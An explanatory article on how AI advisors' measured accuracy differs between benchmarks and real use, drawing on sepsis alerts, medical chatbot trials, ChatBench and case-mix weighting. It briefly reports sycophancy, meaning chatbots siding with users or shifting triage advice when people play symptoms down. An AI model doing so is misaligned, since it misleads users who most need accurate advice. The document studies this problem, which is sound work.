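# Estimating the reliability of AI advisors when human reliance changes their accuracy

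## What does accuracy mean once people act on the advice?

An AI advisor gives an answer, a prediction or a recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include a chatbot that answers a parent's question about a child's rash and a program that estimates, for a judge, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. People who build, buy or regulate such systems usually measure their reliability by running them on cases with known answers and counting the correct answers.

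That count describes a system well as long as people's choices don't affect the result. But people who use an advisor choose which cases to bring and what to say about them. They follow some of the advice and ignore the rest, and what they do next can change the facts used to score it later. The same advisor can therefore have several accuracies at once, even if every measurement is correct.

### One alarm, three accuracies

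Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, sells a program that computes a sepsis score between 0 and 100 for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. The program alerts the staff when the score is above a threshold that the hospital chooses. A doctor then decides whether to order tests, start antibiotics or take no action. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of this program.

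*Standalone accuracy* is the share of cases in a fixed test set that the advisor gets right with no user involved. Epic's engineers need this figure to compare versions on identical records. *In-use accuracy* is the share of the advisor's advice that is right on the cases and information that users actually bring. A doctor on the ward needs to know this, because it measures how often the alerts are right for the current patients, given the tests run so far. *Assisted accuracy* is the share of final human decisions that are right when the advice is available. This is the figure that matters to patients, who care whether the doctor decides correctly.

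In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured the sepsis alarm's performance in use across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The study could not determine whether the alerts led doctors to treat patients any better.

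A regulator or a hospital board also needs to know assisted accuracy, along with something to compare it with. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a hospital should keep the combination of doctor and software only if it beats both the doctor alone and the software alone. In the six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model by itself. A buyer who saw only the model's score would have expected too much of the clinicians using it, and one who saw only the gain over unaided clinicians would have missed that the model did better without them. Khosravi and Huo also point out that once the combination is in use, the hospital sees only the combined results and has to pay for extra readings to learn how the doctor or the software would have done alone.

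Standalone tests are still useful. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more testing of human–AI teams, but would keep standalone tests as a fast and cheap screen and save studies with real participants for systems close to deployment. It criticizes researchers for often treating the standalone question as the only one worth asking.

### Five ways that use changes the figure

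1. Users choose the cases, so an advisor that mostly receives easy ones will score better than an equally good advisor that receives hard ones.
2. Users supply the information: Epic's program gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap.
3. Users decide when to follow the advice, and assisted accuracy depends on whether they reject the wrong alerts or the right ones.
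4. Acting on the advice can change the outcome it predicted (outcome performativity), as in the example that Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give of a school that helps the pupils whom a program expects to drop out.
5. The decisions that follow the advice can become the answer key, since a hospital that identifies sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics may count an alert as right because the alert prompted the orders.

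The case mix (the proportions of easy, hard and other cases) and the information supplied change how often the advice is right. Following or ignoring the advice changes how often the decision is right. Effects on outcomes and on the answer key can change the advice's score even when its quality stays the same. Successful treatment makes good alerts look like false alarms, which lowers the score, while an answer key built from the doctors' own orders tends to raise it.

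### Ranking patients and stating risks

The share of right answers is a poor measure for rare events, though it works well enough for exam questions. In the Michigan figures from Wong and colleagues' study, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. The program flagged 25 of those and missed 16, and it also flagged some 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis. It was therefore right on about 820 visits, while a program that never raised an alarm would have been right on 959.

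Whether 163 false alarms are too many for 25 true ones depends on how much harm or wasted effort a false alarm causes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. Guidance often recommends the more extensive operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for every one that a patient with cancer needed. A hit rate of 13% is therefore not necessarily too low, and it may be acceptable when an alarm prompts only a quick bedside check.

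Medical researchers therefore usually report two other properties. *Discrimination* is the extent to which a system assigns higher risk scores to people who have the condition than to people who do not. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's program scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems.

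A system is well *calibrated* if the risks it estimates match what then happens, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A system can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without ranking them well. In an example from Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, dividing every risk estimate by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged but gives a woman who almost certainly has cancer an estimated risk of less than 1%. Epic's sepsis score is useful mainly as a ranking. At the hospitals studied in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. A doctor could use the score to decide whom to see first, but not to tell a family what the chances were.

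A model's calibration can also worsen over time while its ability to rank patients by risk holds steady. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked patients about equally well throughout a decade in Great Britain and Ireland, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85. At the start of that period it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe this case in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* and argue that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking when a model is used in a new place or gets older.

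### Where the right answers come from

All these measures need a *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer established independently of the advice. Often nobody has one as reliable as the calculations require. In another case from the same 2023 article, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52.

Researchers use hospital records to determine whether a patient had sepsis, and they can choose among several official definitions. Dutta and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the AUROC of Epic's program. They ran the program in *silent deployment* at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, meaning that it scored real patients but clinicians didn't see the scores. Over the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one most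 common in research (Sepsis-3), and 0.94 under one based on a federal measure of hospital quality.

The outcome used to measure accuracy can also depend on the advice. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. They acknowledge that the measured accuracy may have been inflated because doctors at their sites could see the alerts. They find it somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. This is limited evidence, because alerts could change which patients receive the orders without changing how many do, and the earlier rates came from hospitals where the first version was already alerting doctors.

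### Trust and reliance

A person decides how to respond to the alert, and researchers describe that response using two terms that are easy to confuse. *Trust* is a belief or attitude about how good the advisor is. *Reliance* is a behaviour, the extent to which the person's decision follows the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. A doctor with a low opinion of the sepsis alarm may still act on it because there is no time to think it through, and a doctor who thinks highly of it may overrule it because they are confident in a diagnosis they have already made.

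*Over-reliance* is following advice that the person should have rejected, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that the person should have followed. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an advisor makes ten yes-or-no recommendations and gets seven right. The advisor's accuracy is 70% however people use it, but someone who follows every recommendation gets seven decisions right, someone who rejects every one gets three, and someone who rejects only the three wrong ones gets all ten.

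A questionnaire about trust cannot distinguish between these people. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments that checked whether people followed specifically the right advice. Twenty of the experiments recruited novices, so their findings on reliance may not apply to a ward of specialists.

### The outcome that nobody observes

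Suppose the alarm sounds, the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis. Either the alert was false or the treatment worked. To tell which, we would need the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to this patient if the doctor had acted differently. No record contains it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, argue that an alarm already in service should still be judged against the counterfactual outcome, because comparing its alerts with recorded outcomes penalises it for every case it helped prevent.

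Ignoring counterfactuals can be dangerous as well as inaccurate. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case of a model that estimated the risk of death for patients hospitalised with pneumonia, so that doctors could identify low-risk patients to treat safely at home. The model gave low risks to people with asthma. Such patients had done well in the past because they had often received intensive hospital care. The estimate was a fair description of the records, but a doctor who sent asthma patients home because of it would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

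The standard way to address this problem is a *randomised trial*. Researchers assign patients, doctors or cases to groups by chance, for instance with or without the alerts. This makes the groups alike on average, so the results in one group can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other. The estimate applies only to averages, and what would have happened to an individual patient remains unknown. Van Geloven and colleagues also note that trials tend to be small and that strict entry rules exclude many of the patients doctors actually see. If an alarm is already in service, a hospital could withhold its output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff depend on the tool, those patients may be worse off without it.

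### Whose accuracy, on which cases, and when

Accuracy measured at some hospitals may not hold at others, as the first version of Epic's sepsis program shows. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The review *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that individual outside results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's range may still have been correct for the sites where Epic measured it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call any single validation "only a snapshot", because patients and measurement habits differ between hospitals and change over the years.

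Accuracy depends on the cases, even inside one organisation. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of a score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Accuracy also depends on the users, because they produce the inputs. In a study of ovarian tumours across 19 hospitals, the recorded share of patients taking hormonal therapy ranged from roughly zero to 20% depending on the clinician, and the clinicians who recorded high rates had asked more thoroughly.

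The period covers the calendar dates, when the advice arrives, and the time allowed for the predicted event to follow. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers counted only the scores the first version produced before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it had given higher risks to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis. After that order, the doctor already suspects an infection, so an alert adds little. Wong and colleagues show the effect of the time window. When they counted each Michigan visit once, over the whole stay, 13% of flags were right, but when they counted every 15-minute score separately and required sepsis to follow within four hours, about 2% were.

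The Michigan result covers adults treated at one large academic hospital between November 2024 and March 2025, excluding those who developed sepsis in the first hour before any blood count was available. With the threshold at a level that caught 60% of the remaining sepsis cases, 13% of the visits the program flagged went on to meet the Sepsis-3 definition during the same stay. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, the corresponding figure was 20%.

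## Do test scores predict how accurate an advisor is with real users?

Epic's sepsis program takes its inputs from the hospital record, but a chatbot has only what the user types, and the user must interpret the reply without a doctor's training. Developers nevertheless test chatbots mainly on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and give the model each question in full. Many people depend on chatbots' answers. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

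Two studies have compared a model's own score on a set of problems with the scores of people who used the model to solve the same problems. In both, the model's score predicted its users' scores poorly.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed unanimously on the best course of action in each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

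Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Three of the four groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The team collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. It also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

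The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone picked the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. The control group, who used their usual methods, chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. It would therefore have been wrong, for both tasks, to infer from the models' scores that a chatbot would help people more than their usual methods.

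A patient's safety depends more on the choice of action, although the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is the more striking of the two. The models started with lower accuracy in choosing an action, and for Llama 3 the gap between the model's accuracy and its users' was not statistically significant.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned, which shows roughly where the accuracy went.

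| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models could solve 95% of cases when given the full scenario. When users described the problem instead, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, and users ended up with a right answer in less than 35%. The drop from 95% to 69% is a fall in in-use accuracy. The drop from 69% to less than 35% is at least as large, and it happened after the model had already suggested a correct answer.

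The ranking of the models also changed between stages. Command R+ had the lowest score alone and the highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so these differences may be due to chance, but the results give a buyer little reason to choose a model by its standalone score.

The scoring behind these percentages was generous, since one match anywhere in a list was enough. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than someone choosing at random. Part of the second loss occurs because a shorter list has fewer chances of containing a match.

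To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the worst case, two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

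An example in *CARE-Bench* may help explain the second loss. A chatbot gave a dizzy user relevant medical content, but only at the very end of its reply did it include the one thing the user needed to do next, which was to supply some missing information. A doctor scoring the reply might find that step, but a dizzy user might stop reading before reaching it.

The participants in the Oxford trial weren't ill, and earned £2.25 for acting out written descriptions of common conditions. Real patients have more reason to be careful and can check their own symptoms when a chatbot asks, but they are also frightened and have no written summary of their case. So it is hard to know whether the trial makes chatbots look better or worse than they would be with real patients.

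### ChatBench

Doctors can disagree about the right answer to a medical scenario. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided most of that problem by using exam questions. It used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, after removing faulty ones. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning.

The main study had 650 paid participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Each participant answered three questions unaided and then nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. For those nine questions, the researchers randomly assigned people either to go straight to the chatbot or to try each question on their own first. The researchers measured the accuracy of users alone, users with the AI, and the AI alone on the same questions.

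The gap between an AI's score alone and its users' scores depended heavily on how the AI was tested. Many leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter. In that format, the models' scores differed from their users' scores by an average of 21 percentage points, ignoring direction. Chang and colleagues then gave the models the question and answer options without further instructions, let them reply at any length, and used a second model to extract the answer. The average difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the apparent gap between test and use had come from the artificial answer format.

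Although the remaining gap looks modest, the model's accuracy on a question was a poor guide to users' accuracy on it. The researchers compared the model's accuracy over 50 attempts at each question with the accuracy of the people using it. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who tried the question themselves first, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A correlation of 0.45 means that the model's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in users' scores. Some of the mismatch is noise, because only a few people answered each question. But the researchers calculated that, with the same amount of noise, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on every question. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of unaided users reached a correlation of only 0.55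 to 0.63.

A test can rank models correctly even if it fails to predict their accuracy with users on individual questions. In ChatBench, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models answered alone. It still led when people used the models, but by only 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. Chang and colleagues point out that with a gap this narrow, a company might sensibly prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device.

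A developer can't estimate accuracy with users by subtracting a fixed amount from the test score, because the difference varies by model. People using GPT-4o scored lower than the model alone on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

### How users lower and raise a model's accuracy

In a benchmark, the model receives the exact question and answers it, and the tester records that answer. Only 34% of the ChatBench conversations followed this pattern.

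GPT-4o users sometimes ended up with wrong answers to questions that the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 64% of these conversations, the model never gave the user the correct answer. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Users ignoring good advice can therefore explain at most 36% of these conversations. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question. Often the user asked a related question that left out a fact needed for the calculation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the equivalent problem in medicine the "preformulation gap", because the writer of a test case has already worked out which facts matter and a patient has not.

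Users also correct models' mistakes. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a user with the model answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the way the user asked led the model to the right answer. In others, the model was still wrong but the user chose correctly anyway. This happened more with Llama-3.1-8b, which made more mistakes for users to catch. These corrections help explain why the gap between the two models shrank.

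The chatbots helped on balance. Among people who tried each question first, 54% of wrong answers became right with the AI's help and 10% of right answers became wrong. In the Oxford study, by contrast, chatbot users did no better than the control group. But that control group could search the web, while the unaided participants in ChatBench had only their own knowledge. A 2026 reanalysis of the ChatBench data bears on a separate question, whether a more accurate model can lower its users' accuracy.

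### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers would like a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their ten scenarios. They told a model to act as the patient, consult one of the three chatbots and answer the same two questions, repeating each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing the right action in one scenario than in another, real people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores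 were unrelated. A developer using the simulation to find the dangerous scenarios would have picked the wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues had more success, but only after they trained the simulator on real conversations. Before training, its results had a correlation of about 0.4 with those of real users, which was lower than the correlation from testing the model alone with free replies. The simulator made too few of the mistakes that people make. They then trained it on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the other questions.

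| How the accuracy of real users was predicted | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, single-letter answers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free replies | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The improvement over free replies is substantial for GPT-4o and slight for Llama-3.1-8b. The test conditions were also favourable, because the new questions were on the same subjects, and the simulator faced the same two chatbots and imitated the same pool of participants. A developer who wants a simulator for worried parents would first have to collect conversations with worried parents. The simulator could then reduce the number of further studies needed. ChatBench doesn't show that the simulator would still work with a new chatbot that asks different questions.

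Simulated patients can be useful for comparing advisors under equal conditions, even if they don't predict what real users will do. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with at most 20 exchanges per case. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer exchanges. Ordinary medical benchmarks don't test the skill of diagnosing by asking questions, because they supply the facts at the start. They often supply the possible answers too, and removing those options lowered the models' scores by 10 to 26 points.

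### Testing the model instead of the product

Researchers usually access a model through its *API* (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to it directly. The public uses a chat product such as the ChatGPT website, where the company adds hidden instructions, filters and tools. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether this difference affects benchmark scores. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both ways, with the two requests in each pair sent within seconds of each other.

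All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 3.4 points on average. Their results were also slightly more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The 3.4-point gap is small compared with the effects of real users in ChatBench, but large enough that it can change which of two good models ranks higher. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat product. Rankings carried over well from the API to the chat product on a benchmark where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, but hardly at all on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%.

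Copying the chat product's settings in API tests doesn't reliably close the gap between their scores. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of the product's hidden instructions to their API requests, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five models they could test this way. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, which makes them larger than 3.4.) Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably help either. Companies may be serving different versions of a model through the API and the chat product, which outsiders can't check, but whatever the cause, the API score doesn't accurately measure how good the chat product is.

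The audit involved no real users. The researchers used standard benchmark questions, switched off the products' memory and prevented web searches as far as they could. The audit therefore isolates one source of error, and people's incomplete questions could add more error.

### Advice that shifts towards the user's view

The largest gap in the audit was on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to side with whoever is asking. The test uses posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses who is at fault. A model that supports the writer in both versions is disregarding the facts. The rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 did this was 28.4 points higher in the chat product than through the API, and the rate for the faster setting of Gemini 3 Flash was 19 points higher. A developer who measured sycophancy only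 through the API would have badly underestimated it for both models in the chat product.

The same thing can happen with medical advice, not only with matters of judgement such as quarrels. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In some versions of their cases, friends or family played the symptoms down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that these remarks shifted the advice in borderline cases, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Because the opinions came from other people, the study only indirectly tests what happens when users state their own.

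Models differ a good deal in how consistent their advice is across versions of the same case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on two of the emergency cases, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had made a reassuring remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 versions of an asthma attack and 9 of the 16 versions of a dangerous complication of diabetes, and its advice varied particularly when the remark was present.

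Real users often reveal their opinions, but exam questions rarely include the asker's opinion, so a high exam score is weak evidence of how an advisor responds to one. Several people in the Oxford trial asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed the answers they could get. An advisor that leans towards the user's guess will look accurate when the guess is right, but it will fail the users who guess wrong and most need a second opinion. Its accuracy in use therefore depends partly on how much its users already know.

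### Are these results out of date?

Both studies with people used models from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. OpenAI made this objection when the Oxford results appeared, citing internal data showing that its current models answer health questions much better than the one in the trial, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers answered that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

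Better medical knowledge can do little to reduce the largest loss in the trial, because the models alone already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A newer model would have to help its users mainly by asking for missing facts and by making the important part of its reply hard to miss. Better knowledge could help more with the course of action, where the 2024 models were right only 56.3% of the time.

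The newer triage studies support the Oxford researchers less strongly than they may appear to. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from four cases in 16 versions each, and the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of all 60 original cases to six models from 2025 and 2026. With the original instructions, 81.8% of the answers fell within the range the doctors had judged acceptable. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time.

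When the researchers rewrote the emergencies as ordinary messages from patients and let the models reply freely, the failure rate rose to 50%. All of those failures were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Of all the free replies, 60% told the user to seek more urgent care depending on something the user had to check or report, and a single-message test can't measure what would have happened next. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, free replies improved the results. Three models chose the emergency option between 0% and 24% of the time when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could write freely. The failure rate of current models on emergencies therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the question, and none of these tests included users.

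The best recent evidence with real users comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, through set questions or a minimum number of exchanges, and achieved "an average of 27.57% higher accuracy". A version that asked a doctor's standard questions did about as well as one that chose its own.

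This suggests that better design can reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial, the one caused by missing information. But the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if any of the chatbot's top five suggestions matched a diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health professional, and only 1,228 participants reported one. The version in which users led the conversation ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's suggestions, so their results don't show whether people picked the right one or went to the right place for care.

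*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) looks more directly at users. Its researchers offered a trial to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app and compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided versions were more likely to report feeling prepared and confident about what to ask. Those feelings may not reflect how accurate the advice was. In the Oxford trial, one reason participants gave for their choices was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

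As of early December 2026, no known study had repeated the Oxford trial with human participants and current models. A repeat would need to record the users' final decisions as well as the chatbot's suggestions, because more than half of the loss in accuracy in 2024 occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer.

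## How does the users' choice of cases change the measured accuracy?

The Oxford researchers and the ChatBench team chose the problems their participants worked on. Outside a study, people choose which problems to take to an advisor. A doctor may want a second opinion only on the puzzling scans, and a student may ask only about the questions they can't answer. These choices determine the case mix and so affect the advisor's in-use accuracy.

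### One advisor, two correct scores

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 cases, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. Its AI advisor is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The doctors need little help with easy cases, so they consult the advisor on only 100 of them, compared with 180 of the hard ones. Assume for now that the easy cases they bring are typical of easy cases, and the hard ones typical of hard cases.

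| | All cases | Advisor right | Cases the doctors bring | Advisor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 180 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 280 | 203 (72.5%) |

The advisor's standalone accuracy is 88% and its in-use accuracy is 72.5%. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding whether to run the advisor on every case needs the standalone figure.

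Comparing in-use scores from places with different case mixes can lead to mistakes. A second clinic might have a worse advisor, right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If the doctors there consult it on 700 easy cases and 20 hard ones, it is right on 640 of the 720, or 89%. A buyer who compared the two clinics' logs would pick the worse product. Within one clinic, an advisor's score will also fall without any change in the software if doctors stop asking about easy cases as they get to know it.

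### Weighting the cases

If the clinic knows how likely doctors were to bring each kind of case, it can recover the 88% from the 280 cases it has. The method is *inverse-probability weighting*, which means counting each case by one divided by its chance of being in the sample. Doctors brought one easy case in eight, so each easy case counts as 8. They brought nine hard cases in ten, so each hard case counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The estimate is the total weight of the cases the advisor got right, divided by the total weight of all the cases:

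(95 × 8 + 108 × 1.11) / (100 × 8 + 180 × 1.11) = (760 + 120) / (800 + 200) = 88%

Each easy case in the log counts as eight cases, itself and seven others that the doctors handled alone. The clinic therefore needs to know how many cases it never showed to the advisor, and it needs enough logged cases of each kind. If the doctors had brought only five easy cases to the advisor, each would have counted as 160, and one more mistake on them would have lowered the estimate by 16 percentage points.

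A more serious problem arises when the doctors' choices depend on something the clinic does not record. Suppose 200 of the 800 easy cases have an odd detail, such as an unusual drug, and the advisor is right on 80% of those and on all 600 of the others. Its accuracy on easy cases is still 95%. But doctors ask more often when they see the odd detail, so their 100 easy cases include 80 with it and 20 without it. The advisor gets 84 of them right. The clinic, which knows only that the cases are easy, gives each one a weight of 8 and estimates overall accuracy at 79%. If it had recorded the detail, it could have given the cases with it a weight of 2.5 and those without it a weight of 30, and the estimate would again have been 88%.

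People's reasons for asking for advice often go unrecorded. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined how people's confidence in themselves and in the AI affects whether they seek its advice. A hospital's records contain the patient's age and test results, but usually not how sure the doctor felt.

Weighting also fails if users never bring a certain kind of case, because the weight for those cases would be one divided by zero. If the doctors bring only hard cases, the log contains no information about the easy ones. The advisor might be right on none or all of the easy cases, so its accuracy on the full 1,000 could lie anywhere between 12% and 92%. A larger log of hard cases would not narrow that range.

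### Random audits

The clinic can fix this by choosing some of the cases itself. In a *random audit*, it draws cases at random from the full list, whether or not a doctor asked about them, runs the advisor on each one, and has an expert who hasn't seen the advice determine the right answer. The doctors' confidence, or any other unrecorded reason for asking, then can't affect which cases enter the sample. With 200 audited cases, the estimate of 88% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

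An audit takes less work if the clinic already has the right answers for the cases that doctors brought, because it then needs a random sample only from the other 720. The advisor would be right on about 94% of those, or 677 cases. Adding the 203 correct answers from the log gives 880. The clinic can also audit rare or dangerous cases at a higher rate and correct for that by weighting. These weights are reliable because the clinic sets each case's chance of being audited, rather than estimating it from the doctors' behaviour.

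Silent deployment, which Dutta and colleagues used for the sepsis alarm, goes further by scoring every patient. But both methods require a full list of cases, and someone has to find the right answer even when no doctor ordered the test that would show it. A hospital has a list of its patients, but a company that runs a public chatbot has no list of the questions people decided not to ask. It could ask users at random times for whatever problem they were working on, but they could refuse or withhold the problems they cared about most.

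### METR's trials with programmers

In its trials of AI coding tools, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that people's choice of tasks can distort even a randomised comparison. The trials measured how long tasks took, not whether any advice was right, so they do not estimate an advisor's accuracy.

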